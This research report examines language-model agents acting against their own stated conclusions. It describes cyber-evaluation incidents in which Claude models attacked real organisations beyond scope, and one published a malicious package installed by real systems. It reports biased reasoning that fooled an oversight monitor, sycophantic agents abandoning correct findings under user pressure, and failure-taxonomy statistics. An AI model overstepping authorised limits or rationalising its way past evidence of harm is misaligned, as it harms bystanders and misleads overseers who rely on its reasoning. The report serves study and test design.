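# Why language-model agents act against conclusions they have just stated, and how to test for it

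## What counts as acting against one's own conclusion

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, writing an action, receiving the result and then writing the next action. Companies use such agents to edit code, fill in web forms and manage jobs on servers. Many agents also record their findings as they work, and sometimes an agent records a correct finding and then takes an action that makes no sense given that finding. This matters to anyone who supervises agents by reading their logs, because a reader who sees a correct finding normally expects the matching action.

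KrishanKVerma wrote *Can we catch a misleading AI agent?* (2026), on monitoring agents' reasoning, and later ran separate tests on browser agents. In one test, an agent built on Llama-3.3-70B had to log in to a practice website with a username and password. The login counted as successful if the page's "Login" link changed to "Logout". The agent filled in both fields and clicked the Login button, and the login worked. For its fourth step, it recorded the reason "Logout link is present, indicating a successful login" and clicked the Logout link. That ended the session and brought back the Login link, and the agent finished by reporting "Login link is present, indicating a successful login."

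The Llama agent logged itself out in 34 of 89 runs. KrishanKVerma then put three decoy links at the top of the page, which moved Logout from first to fourth in the list of elements the agent received, and the agent never logged itself out in 26 runs. The link's position therefore affected where the extra click landed. Position does not explain why the agent made an extra click at all, since a second model, Mistral Small, also received a list with Logout first, made nearly the same observation, and stopped without clicking it. The evidence comes from one person's tests on one page, and nobody can rerun the original set-up because the company that served the Llama model has since withdrawn it.

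An invented example is easier to vary than a real one. In this one, an agent has started a long job on a server. It reads the job's log, which ends in an out-of-memory error, and sees that the job is missing from the list of running processes. It writes, "The job has crashed." Its next action is to schedule a check on the job in thirty minutes.

### How an agent produces its next action

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, combines instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the text and sends the longer text back. A single user request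 can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

The model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The model generates tool calls the same way. A stated conclusion affects the next call only by changing these probabilities. Suppose that after "The job has crashed" the model gives a restart command a probability of 0.7 and a scheduled check 0.2 (invented numbers). The agent will then schedule the check in about one run in five, and nothing in the basic loop compares that call with the sentence before it.

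Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, and at zero the software should always pick the most probable token. KrishanKVerma ran the login task at zero, and the share of failed runs still ranged from 10% to 60% between sessions. A single run is therefore weak evidence of what an agent usually does.

The context is all the text the model receives when it writes its next step. To compute each new token, the model uses an operation called attention, which gives weights to the earlier tokens in the context and draws information from them in proportion. A finding in the context is therefore available to the next step, but its influence depends on weights that the model recomputes for each new token.

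A run's transcript can differ from both its outcome and the model's context. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the transcript as the complete record of a run and the outcome as the state in which the run leaves the environment. In the login case, the transcript ends with a claim of success, but the outcome is a logged-out browser. The transcript may also contain text that the model no longer sees. When a Codex conversation grows past a threshold, Bolin explains, the harness replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it. Anthropic also points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together, so an odd action does not by itself show that the model is at fault.

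Many models write reasoning before they act, but not before every action. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* shows two versions of an exchange in which a user asks what 150 units at $50 each would bring in and how that compares with average monthly revenue. In one, the model reasons once, calls a calculator, receives 7,500 and then queries a database without further reasoning. In the other, it writes a short passage of reasoning after each result. An agent that reasons only at the start could read a crash log and make its next call without ever stating that the job had crashed, so there would be no stated conclusion for the call to contradict. Some harnesses also remove reasoning between turns, as Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* described in 2025, which matters for the file-lock experiment discussed later.

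### Four conditions

A finding, here, is a statement about the task or its surroundings that the agent has written as its conclusion. An action contradicts a finding when all of the following hold:

1. The agent has stated the finding.
2. The finding is still in the context when the model writes the action.
3. Nothing that has entered the context since then counts against the finding.
4. The finding rules the action out, or makes it pointless for the task at hand.

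The agent must have stated its conclusion, because otherwise an observer could credit it with a belief it never wrote down and then accuse it of ignoring that belief. The requirement about new evidence has a parallel in *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of 36 ways in which agent workflows go wrong. It includes "contradictory reasoning", where a model goes against its earlier statements although no new information has come in. If a new log line shows the job running again, the agent should drop its finding. An agent that kept it would be making the opposite mistake of acting on a stale finding.

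The definition does not require the conclusion to be true. If an agent misreads the log, wrongly concludes that the job has crashed and then schedules a check on it, the agent has still acted against its own conclusion, even though the check would turn out to be useful.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent failures into ten categories, several of which overlap with this definition. "Action mismatch" covers actions that contradict the agent's reasoning, "step loop" covers repeating earlier steps without justification, and "termination miss" covers continuing to work after the task is complete, which fits the logout click well. The paper's formal test for an action mismatch compares an action only with the purpose of the reasoning step directly before it, whereas this definition also takes in earlier steps. Suppose the agent writes that the job has crashed,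 then writes "I will look at it again in thirty minutes", then schedules the check. The call passes the test because it matches the purpose just before it, even though it contradicts the finding one step earlier. The test also catches failures outside the four conditions, such as a poor choice of tool where the agent has stated no finding.

### The crashed job, varied

Whether the scheduled check counts depends on what the agent's context contained at that step, which a short description leaves out. If the context included a note about a supervisor program that restarts crashed jobs, checking in thirty minutes is a good way to learn whether the restart worked, and the action does not count. Without such a note, the action counts, even if a supervisor not mentioned in the context later restarts the job.

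A user's instruction can also give the check a purpose. If the user asked for a status entry every thirty minutes whatever the state of the job, the check is part of the task and doesn't contradict the agent's conclusion that the job is dead. "Check every thirty minutes until it finishes" is harder to classify. The user presumably wanted to know when the results would be ready, and a dead job will never produce any, but the agent has done exactly what it was told. It seems best to leave such cases out of a count, because a reader of the log couldn't tell whether the agent was acting against its conclusion or just taking the instruction literally.

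A tentative finding does not count. If the agent wrote only that the job "may have crashed" because the log had been silent for ten minutes, checking again later is an ordinary way to find out, though waiting half an hour might be inefficient. But an agent may also hedge when the evidence leaves no real doubt, writing "it looks as if the job has crashed". A tester who wants clean cases should keep only the findings that the agent stated flatly and accept a lower count.

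Cases where the harness has summarised the history are the easiest to misjudge. Suppose forty steps lie between the finding and the scheduled check, and the summary in between mentions the job but not the crash. Someone reading the full transcript will see an agent contradicting itself, but the model did not have the finding in its context when it wrote the call. This does not count as a contradicting action, and the fix belongs in the harness. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that aggressive summarising can discard a detail whose importance only shows later. If the summary did mention the crash, the action counts. Telling the two cases apart requires the saved context from the step where the model wrote the call.

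A second check does not count if it is a sensible confirmation. Listing the processes again straight after finding the job missing takes about a second, and the result could change the agent's next step from restarting the job to leaving it alone. The check in thirty minutes does count, because a dead process will look the same in half an hour and nobody restarts it in the meantime. By the same reasoning, a second call to an unreliable network service does not count, since it may well succeed, but a second call with the same misspelt file name does.

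The constructed example as it first stood does count, then, provided that the context mentions no automatic restart and no standing order for checks.

The logout click meets the conditions on a natural reading, because the agent stated that the login had succeeded, no contrary evidence arrived, and logging out undid the only thing the task required. But the log prints each action before its reason. If the model also generated them in that order, it chose the click before it wrote the sentence about the Logout link. The click would still contradict the sentence, but it would not be a failure to use a finding the agent had already stated.

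### Three links that can break

An agent moves from evidence to a finding, from the finding to a decision, and from the decision to an executed action. A failure at any of these three steps could lead it to schedule a check on a dead job. The agent might misread the log and conclude that the job is still running, in which case the check is a sensible response to a wrong finding and does not contradict it. It might conclude that the job has crashed and decide to wait anyway. Or it might decide to report the crash but then write a scheduling call instead.

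One poker hand clearly shows a break between finding and decision. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models write out their estimates, the rule they were applying and their decision before each move. In this hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its equity, roughly its chance of winning, at 0.42 and the pot odds, the price of staying in as a share of the pot, at 0.167. It restated its rule, which was to raise if equity exceeded pot odds by more than 0.05. The rule therefore called for a raise at any equity above 0.217, but the model announced a call because the hand had only "marginal strength". Wang calls the two steps "reasoning to conclusion" and "conclusion to action", where the conclusion is the announced move. This report calls the announced move a decision and the estimates findings. Wang found that the models nearly always executed the move they had announced, so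 in those games the break came between the findings and the decision.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies a simpler setting, movement on a small grid. It includes three illustrative failures in which a model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose that direction anyway.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) gives two possible explanations for a correct finding followed by a wrong decision: either the factual questions missed something the decision depended on, or the model had every relevant fact and did not combine them into the right action. Only the second shows that the model failed to use what it had. The crashed job is ambiguous in the same way. "The job has crashed" makes a later check pointless only if crashed jobs on this server stay down, and an agent may state the finding without having established that they do.

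*JFTA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models trace malfunctions through a tree of possible causes, includes an example of a model deciding on one action and taking another. In its reasoning, the model decided to check one possible cause, a training problem that arises when a neural network has too many layers. Its reply should have asked the user to confirm that fault, but it offered the fault as the explanation instead.

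A reader can distinguish these two later breaks only if the log includes the agent's statement of its decision, separate from its finding and its action. The login record contains only a correct observation and a click, so it doesn't show whether the model decided to click Logout, or decided to stop and then clicked anyway. The section on test design covers how to build a test that keeps the links separate.

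In work on language models, "self-consistency" usually refers to a technique that samples several answers to the same question, each with its own reasoning, and takes the most common one. That technique compares separate attempts, whereas a contradicting action is a mismatch between an earlier sentence and a later act within a single attempt. An agent could schedule the pointless check in all twenty of twenty samples, and the samples would agree even though each one contained the contradiction.

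## Conclusions stated and then set aside: three cyber tests and a phone-number test

Three of Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during security tests in 2026 (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 30 July 2026). The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester hides secret text on another machine and the model has to break in and retrieve it. According to the prompt, each model was in a simulation and had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the prompt set no limits on where the model could look.

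Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of these runs, across three incidents, ended in unauthorised access. In each incident, the model wrote at some point that its target was or might be real, while its task still required an attack.

### What each model did with its finding

Claude Opus 4.7 produced four of the six runs. It failed to get the secret from its fictional target, came across a real company with nearly the same name and attacked that company instead. In all four runs it wrote in its reasoning that the system was real. In two it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise, and it never stopped because of what it had found.

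The attack is a contradicting action only if the finding rules it out. Finding that the target is a real company does not rule out the attack by itself, since companies hire people to attack their systems. It comes close when combined with the prompt, because a simulation without internet access should not include a live company website. On that reading, the two runs in which the model gave no explanation each contain a contradicting action. In the other two, the model added a claim it had no evidence for, which made the attack consistent with what it had written.

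Later tests make even the unexplained runs less clear. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, paused one of the four runs at several points and questioned the model. The model said the company was real 89% of the time, but it also said it had authorisation 75% of the time. The researchers then had the model write its next actions again from a decision point, a saved moment that can be replayed under changed conditions. With nothing changed, the model acted against the real site in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record that showed the business was several years old left the rate at about 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut it to about 23%, nearly all of which was reading pages, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

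So Opus 4.7 acted on a view about permission that it had no basis for, and its finding that the company was real made little difference. When the researchers asked who had granted permission, it conceded in every sample that its actions were not permitted. The model could evidently work out the conclusion that would have ruled out the attack, but it did not state that conclusion during the run, and the definition covers only stated conclusions.

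Claude Mythos 5 came closer to stating such a conclusion. It planned to publish a malicious software package on a public registry. Anthropic reports that at action 81 of 1,881, the model wrote that the registry's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it wrote that if this were the real internet, publishing would be a real-world attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation after all, because it did not recognise the certificate authorities (the bodies that vouch for a website's identity) and took the systems' 2026 date as proof of staging. Both the authorities and the date were real. The model did not reconsider, and more than 1,300 actions later it published the package, which fifteen real systems installed.

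Mythos 5 revised its finding badly, moving from "this looks real" to "this is a simulation" on very weak grounds. When it published the package, its stated conclusion was that the registry was simulated, and publishing was consistent with that. The harness had also condensed the history at about action 870, so the warning may no longer have been in the context when the model published.

A replay experiment with Mythos 5 came closer to showing a model act against its stated conclusion. Anthropic restarted the run at action 67, just before the model committed to the plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it then acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. In one replay it wrote "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding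 regardless".

These replays seem to count, at least where the next step could do harm. A tentative finding such as "might be real" normally would not count, but the possibility alone is enough to rule out a step that could damage a stranger's computer. When the researchers added a line stating flatly that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published by the planned route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

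The remaining incident involved an internal research model that Anthropic expects to be about as capable as Mythos 5. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, misread the evidence and decided that it was a complete replica. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it. Stopping was consistent with that last conclusion, so this is neither a contradicting action nor a bad revision.

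The stop was unusual. Anthropic replayed the run from that point for up to ten actions at a time, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. The researchers then wrote the opening of the model's reasoning. The model stopped every time when the opening asserted that the situation was real, in 14% of replays when it was neutral, and never when it asserted a simulation. A sentence supplied by researchers may not work exactly like one the model writes unprompted. But the result suggests that this model would usually stop once it had written that the situation was real, and that it seldom wrote this.

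### Anthropic's first explanation and its correction

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, and they had, "arguably reasonably", assumed that what they encountered was a simulation. Anthropic warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison, but it drew some optimism from its most recent model being the one that stopped.

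The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real organisations, and the prompt explains why the models first assumed these were part of the exercise. Neither explains why Opus 4.7 carried on after writing that the company was real. A human tester in that position would probably stop and ask somebody.

Anthropic soon changed its account. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, it still blamed a failure of operational security but also blamed the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to take harmful actions. On 9 September, it said that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had said they believed. It now attributed the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models read evidence in ways that favoured what they were already doing.

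One piece of evidence for biased reasoning is a comparison between Mythos 5 mid-run and fresh copies of the same model. The researchers showed the copies each tool result from the run on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence that way at only three actions, about 1% of the total. Bias cannot account for all of this gap. The copies had not read the original's prompt, which said there was no internet access and so gave the original some reason to discount what it saw. The researchers also asked the copies directly, whereas the original had to raise the question itself and did not address it at 27% of its actions.

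When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked a follow-up question about why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. After the researchers pointed out that it had said it would not take this step against a real target, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. It had learned nothing about the target between the two answers, and the only change was that the 5% figure now counted against its plan.

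Anthropic acknowledges two limitations of these results: the wording of a question affected the model's answers, and language models did most of the grading. The tests also weaken the case for the July optimism about newer models. At the point where the internal research model had stopped, Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14% of replays and Opus 5 in none. Both are newer than the models in the incidents, and both did better than Mythos 5 at most of the other points tested.

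Outsiders can check part of this because Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript. It has also signed an agreement giving METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to the transcripts and staff. On 5 November, METR published a report on Anthropic's internal research, but according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that report is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents.

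The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised this and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the harness made the abort command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times, and in the meantime it broke into a third party's machine that it mistook for part of the exercise. The harness had prevented the model from acting on its conclusion that the task was impossible, but someone skimming the log would see an agent carrying on despite that conclusion.

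In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose rather than through a misconfiguration. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, an Italian news report on the institute's later analysis, adds that the model more than once recognised that an action would be harmful and took it anyway. That would be a fairly plain contradicting action, but the article gives no count. It also says that the model often concluded wrongly that its targets were simulated, so some of these cases may be bad revisions like the one in Anthropic's test.

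### A phone number marked "Not in Use"

Security tests are an unusual setting, because the task itself is to attack something. A similar reversal can occur in office work, with a user supplying the pressure. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KC-Bench*, built 238 tasks in which an agent's sources of information disagree. A language model plays the user, and the agent can look things up in a database before it acts. The tasks fall into three groups:

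- In 71 "region" tasks, the user states something false about the world, such as the wrong birthplace for a historical figure.
- In 93 "retail" tasks, the user gives an email address that matches a customer record and a name that doesn't.
- In 74 "personal assistant" tasks, the database holds both an expired and a current record for the same contact, and the user asks for the expired one.

The agent must follow written rules, such as comparing contact lists with contact histories before contacting anyone, and asking when the evidence is inconclusive. Nothing in the rules indicates that a task contains a conflict. An agent succeeds only if it explicitly notices the conflict and neither exposes nor changes protected data. A language model graded each run, and human annotators checked the grades. The human-verified success rates were as follows:

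| Model | Region | Retail | Personal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | 51% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 7% | 51% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 73% | 57% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 38% | 46% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 12% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 51% | 19% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18% | 65% | 70% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 62% | 66% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 68% | 38% | 67% |

In a personal assistant task, the database returned a valid phone number and an old one marked "Not in Use". Some models correctly inferred that the old number had expired. The simulated user then insisted on the old number over several turns, and models including GPT-5.1 revised their conclusion and passed it to the tool. Lyu and colleagues call this "temporal sycophancy". Sycophancy is the usual term for a model agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy.

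The table does not show how common this is. GPT-5.1 failed 28 of the 74 personal assistant tasks, but Lyu and colleagues do not separate failures in which the agent never noticed the expired record from those in which it noticed and then backed down. They also ran each task only once per model. They used temperature zero, but KrishanKVerma's login results still varied at that setting.

How to classify the phone call depends on what the user said. If the user had said "I rang that number yesterday and it worked", that would have been new evidence, and the agent would have been right to reconsider. If the user had said "Use it anyway", the agent could have followed the order without changing its conclusion, for example by replying "This number is out of service, but I'll try it as you ask". In the case Lyu and colleagues describe, the user only insisted, and the agent changed its mind about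 the number. That makes it a bad revision, like Mythos 5's return to the simulation.

Lyu and colleagues use "temporal sycophancy" only as a description of behaviour. Training on human preferences could plausibly teach models to give way to users, but their benchmark does not isolate the effect of any training method. The user's insistence does seem to matter. In the 27 tasks about birthplaces, of which the best model got seven right, agents began to reason correctly only once the user sounded less sure of the wrong answer, so they apparently had the right fact available. Most of those failures would still fall outside the definition, because an agent that goes along with the user from the start has not stated a finding to abandon.

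### Pressure from the task and from the user

In the phone-number test and most of the cyber runs, something in the agent's context favoured acting against its finding. The Claude models had been instructed to capture a flag they couldn't reach by legitimate means, and GPT-5.1 had a user who kept asking. The agents then changed or bypassed their findings without any good new evidence against them.

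Pressure could explain this pattern, but most of the cases cannot confirm that, because nobody ran the same task without the pressure. Anthropic came closest with the internal research model. Researchers changed its instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. When they replayed the run from the point where the model discovered that its target had gone down, it gave up within four turns every time. In the original run, without that option, it had searched for the target on the public internet.

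Anthropic's training data offers weaker support. An automated classifier looked for training episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion and then violated the constraint. It flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training, so training did not seem to be strengthening the habit. In the largest group of flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests would not check for the violation, though Anthropic found no single root cause for the behaviour. Anthropic also trained a version of the model on more tasks meant to teach appropriate limits, including impossible ones that reward the model only for accepting failure. In simulated tests, that version averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

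Revised findings are especially hard to catch when supervising agents by reading their reasoning. Anthropic ran an automated monitor, built to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions, over the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when the model's reasoning was removed but only about 1% when it was included, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. A check that compares each action only with the agent's latest conclusion would have let the agent publish the package for the same reason. To catch such a case, a reader has to find the earlier, conflicting conclusion and check what evidence the agent received in between.

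## How often it appears in recorded agent transcripts

People found the cases described so far by investigating failures or building tests to provoke them, so these cases are a poor guide to how common the behaviour is. To estimate rates of agent failures in general, several teams have collected large numbers of transcripts and labelled what went wrong in each. Two of their labels look relevant here, one for repeated steps and one for actions that do not match the agent's reasoning. Neither requires the agent to have stated a finding first, so the percentages are hard to use for this subject.

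### People, judging models and rules

A human reader can tell whether an agent had good reason to check a process list again, but reading transcripts is slow. For *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,037 bug reports about agent software by hand, which took two of them about 150 hours each. They developed their categories on a small sample and then divided the remaining 95% between them, so most labels come from a single reader. Even a careful reader of the full transcript can miss that the harness dropped a finding when it summarised the agent's context.

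Many teams therefore give the transcript to another language model, along with written definitions of the labels. Such a model is cheap to run on thousands of transcripts, but it can be swayed by the agent's own account of events. For example, Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated swayed Anthropic's monitor.

Judging models also have trouble with cases that do not fit the labels. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that government bodies from Singapore, Japan, the UK and elsewhere ran together. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two models acted as agents and two others judged them. Human annotators could mark a run "NA" if, for instance, a technical failure made it impossible to tell whether the agent would have behaved safely, but the judging models had to choose a pass or a fail. The annotators could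 also see the judges' verdicts while they worked, which may have pulled their labels towards the judges' and inflated the agreement between them.

The exercise included a measure called "logical consistency", which records whether an agent's reasoning, actions and final output align. The definition gives the example of an agent that carries out a harmful task but states that it refused. A percentage for logical consistency combines cases where the agent wrote a refusal and then acted, which is close to a contradicting action, with cases where it acted and then falsely claimed to have refused.

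A fixed rule, such as flagging every run in which the agent makes the same call three times in a row, requires no judgement, so anyone who applies it to the same logs will get the same count. But this rule would miss the scheduled check on the crashed job and the logout click, since each involves only one ill-judged action. It would also flag an agent that checks on a healthy job every thirty minutes, and it would miss a repeated call whose arguments include the current time. Rules that extract a decision from free text can also get it wrong, a problem that comes up in the poker experiments in the next section.

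### What MAST's percentages measure

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) lists 14 ways in which systems of cooperating agents go wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied it to 1,642 transcripts in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. On the project's website, Cemri, Pan and Stoica explain that the method turns each transcript into a "failure vector", a record of which of the 14 patterns it shows.

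The two most common labels in the published results are "step repetition" (15.7%), in which an agent needlessly repeats steps it has already completed, and "reasoning-action mismatch" (13.2%), in which an agent does something different from what its reasoning called for.

Human annotators applied the labels fairly consistently. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model, acting as the judge, reached 0.77 and found 77% of the failures that people had marked. These are good results for common failures, but a judge of that quality could still give a badly wrong picture of a rare one. Suppose that contradicting actions occurred in 20 of 1,000 transcripts. The judge would find about 15 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the other 980, it would add 49 false alarms, and fewer than a quarter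 of the flagged transcripts would contain the real thing. (The 20 and the 5% are invented.)

The 15.7% is very likely repetition's share of all the labels assigned, not the share of transcripts that contain a repeated step. The 14 percentages add up to exactly 100, which would be unlikely if they were shares of transcripts, because a single transcript can have several failures. The two shares can differ widely. If ten transcripts had four labels each, and six of them had one label for repetition, repetition would make up 15% of the labels but appear in 60% of the transcripts. In a more detailed breakdown by Cemri and colleagues, between 35 and 99 traces in each group of 100 showed repetition, which also supports this reading.

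*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a paper about agents that investigate faults in computer systems, gives the same two percentages as rates "across our trajectories", meaning its own transcripts. However, all 14 of its percentages match MAST's to the first decimal place, which would be very unlikely for different agents doing different work. They include 1.9% for ignoring another agent's input, although the paper's baseline is a single agent. The figures are almost certainly MAST's, so they should not count as independent evidence.

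The mix-up also affects one of the paper's arguments. Jha and colleagues propose having ordinary software, rather than the model, decide what to investigate next. They argue that this removes two groups of failures that make up over two-thirds of those observed. They calculated that share by adding MAST's percentages, so it describes the multi-agent systems in MAST's data, not the agents they set out to improve.

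### Repetition in runs that succeed

Jha and colleagues also labeled their own transcripts. Their agents worked on ITBench, a benchmark in which an agent receives logs, alerts and other records from a faulty system and has to identify the cause. For Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers report step repetition in 71% of successful traces and 59% of failed ones, if the figures follow the order of the sentence that gives them. They may be reversed, because the preceding item in the same list puts failed traces first. Either way, more than half of the successful traces contained repetition, so a repeated step is not by itself a sign that the agent has failed.

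Another label, "incorrect verification", is strongly linked to failure. It means that an agent approved its own faulty output, and it appeared in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed traces and 14% of its successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for gpt-oss-120b.

Jha and colleagues found that most repeated tool calls were failed calls that the agent had made again without correcting them. They suggest that some repetition is a natural part of exploring a problem, since an investigator may return to the same log after learning something new, but they found no evidence that the repeated tool calls were productive in this way. For gpt-oss-120b, about 12% of all tool calls duplicated an earlier one.

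These findings are compatible because an agent can waste several calls and still reach the right answer. A successful outcome therefore doesn't show that a particular repetition was sensible. To judge that, a reader has to know what the agent had learned from the earlier call and whether anything had changed since.

Jha and colleagues also measured how often agents abandoned a plan they had stated. Both o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 did so more than half the time. Abandoning a plan doesn't always mean acting against a conclusion. An agent that plans to inspect the database and then finds a network fault may be right to skip the database. Jha and colleagues give several reasons for abandoned plans, including that agents forget earlier steps as the context grows, and that they settle on a cause too soon and skip the rest of the plan. In the second case, the agent is acting on its latest conclusion,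 which it reached prematurely.

The paper's analysis of missed diagnoses gives some reason to think that acting against known evidence is uncommon, at least in this kind of work. When an agent lacked support for the right answer, it had usually never retrieved the relevant data. In a small category of cases, the agent had the evidence in its context and ignored it. Another category covers agents that named the true cause during the investigation but left it out of the final diagnosis. This is the paper's closest example of agents setting aside their own conclusions, although an agent may mention a possible cause without concluding that it is right.

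### Automatic checks for mismatches and loops

A percentage for a whole transcript does not tell a reader where to look. AgentScope, the tool that Bi and colleagues built around the ten failure categories introduced earlier, tries to find the exact step. It turns a transcript into a graph in which each step is a node carrying a summary of its purpose, reasoning and action, and then runs a separate check for each category. The check for an action mismatch has this form:

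A mismatch exists when an action does not align with the purpose of the reasoning step immediately before it. The check compares that purpose with the action, the tool name and the tool arguments.

The notation fixes which two steps the tool compares, but a language model evaluates "aligned". The model is prompted to check whether the type of action matches the purpose of the previous step, whether the choice of tool suits the task, and whether the action advances the task. It returns true or false with a reason. The result therefore still depends on a model's judgment, though on a much narrower question than what went wrong in the run.

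AgentScope detects step loops by looking for earlier steps that the agent repeats "without justification". It compares stretches of the transcript in pairs, so the number of model calls grows roughly with the square of the number of stretches. In a trial on 20 transcripts, this was the slowest check, at about 85 seconds. Looking for a justification is better than counting identical calls, because an agent may have a reason to repeat a step. But the check does not establish whether the agent had written down what the earlier attempt showed.

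To measure AgentScope's accuracy, Bi and colleagues introduced failures into successful agent runs and checked the altered transcripts by hand, which gave them 303 transcripts with a known failure at a known step. AgentScope identified the exact step in 28% to 35% of them and the right category in 42% to 46%, depending on which model it used and whether it received the correct solution to the task. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, given the whole transcript and the list of categories in one prompt, identified the step in 2% to 4% and the category in 18% to 21%.

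AgentScope is clearly better than that baseline, but it still misses the right step about two times in three. The scores also combine all ten categories, so its accuracy on mismatches or loops alone could be higher or lower. Inserted failures may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. On a separate set of 184 transcripts with failures marked by people, AgentScope found the exact step 22% to 38% of the time, and when it used GPT-5.1, it did not consistently beat simpler methods. Bi and colleagues attribute part of this to the fact that the annotators usually marked the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the one that most harmed the outcome.

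When an agent acts against its own conclusion, annotators who agree about what it did wrong may still mark different steps as the error. For example, if an agent finds that a job is dead, decides to wait and only later schedules a check, one annotator might mark the decision to wait and another the call that schedules the check.

### Who is expected to fix the fault

It is not obvious who should repair such a fault once it is found. Chen and colleagues studied what they call agent-reactive bugs, which appear only when the model responds in a particular way and the harness handles that response badly. Of the 3,037 reports they sorted from Codex, Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI, 255 (8.4%) were of this kind.

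That figure does not measure how often runs fail. Chen and colleagues kept only reports that had attracted discussion or a proposed code change, and people do not report every fault they encounter. Many of these bugs also make the agent produce a plausible but wrong result without an error message, so some users will never notice them.

One Codex report describes a failure to which both the model and the harness contributed. The main agent started a second agent to carry out part of a task. The harness copied the main agent's context into the second agent and added an instruction to treat the next message as its own assignment. The second agent ignored that instruction, behaved as if it were the main agent, and started further agents, which did the same. Following the instruction would have avoided the problem. The harness could presumably also have prevented it by giving the second agent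 only its own assignment or by not letting it start other agents.

Chen and colleagues found that users often ask for safeguards in the harness, while the projects' developers may blame the model or respond slowly to the proposed fix. Both positions are understandable. A user who keeps seeing an agent repeat a failed call wants the harness to block the third attempt, whatever the cause. A developer may worry that the block would also stop legitimate retries, or expect the next model to make it unnecessary. The developers of LangChain and CrewAI cannot retrain the models their users plug in, which come from many companies. OpenAI and Google, which make Codex and Gemini-CLI, could in principle change either the model or the harness.

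The dispute also affects the count, because if the project's developers attribute an odd action to poor model performance, they may close the report without recording what the agent had concluded beforehand. The second Codex agent, for example, disobeyed an instruction, but the account doesn't show it stating a finding and then acting against it.

### From labels to contradicting actions

MAST's annotations record which types of failure a transcript contains but not the steps at which they occur, so Bi and colleagues left that dataset out of their tests. Without the steps, counting how many of the mismatches were contradicting actions would require going back to the transcripts and checking each mismatch against the four conditions set out earlier.

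Such a recount would remove some cases, such as an agent that repeats a search without commenting on the first result. An agent that says it will open one file and then opens another has departed from its plan, but its action may not conflict with anything it has found out.

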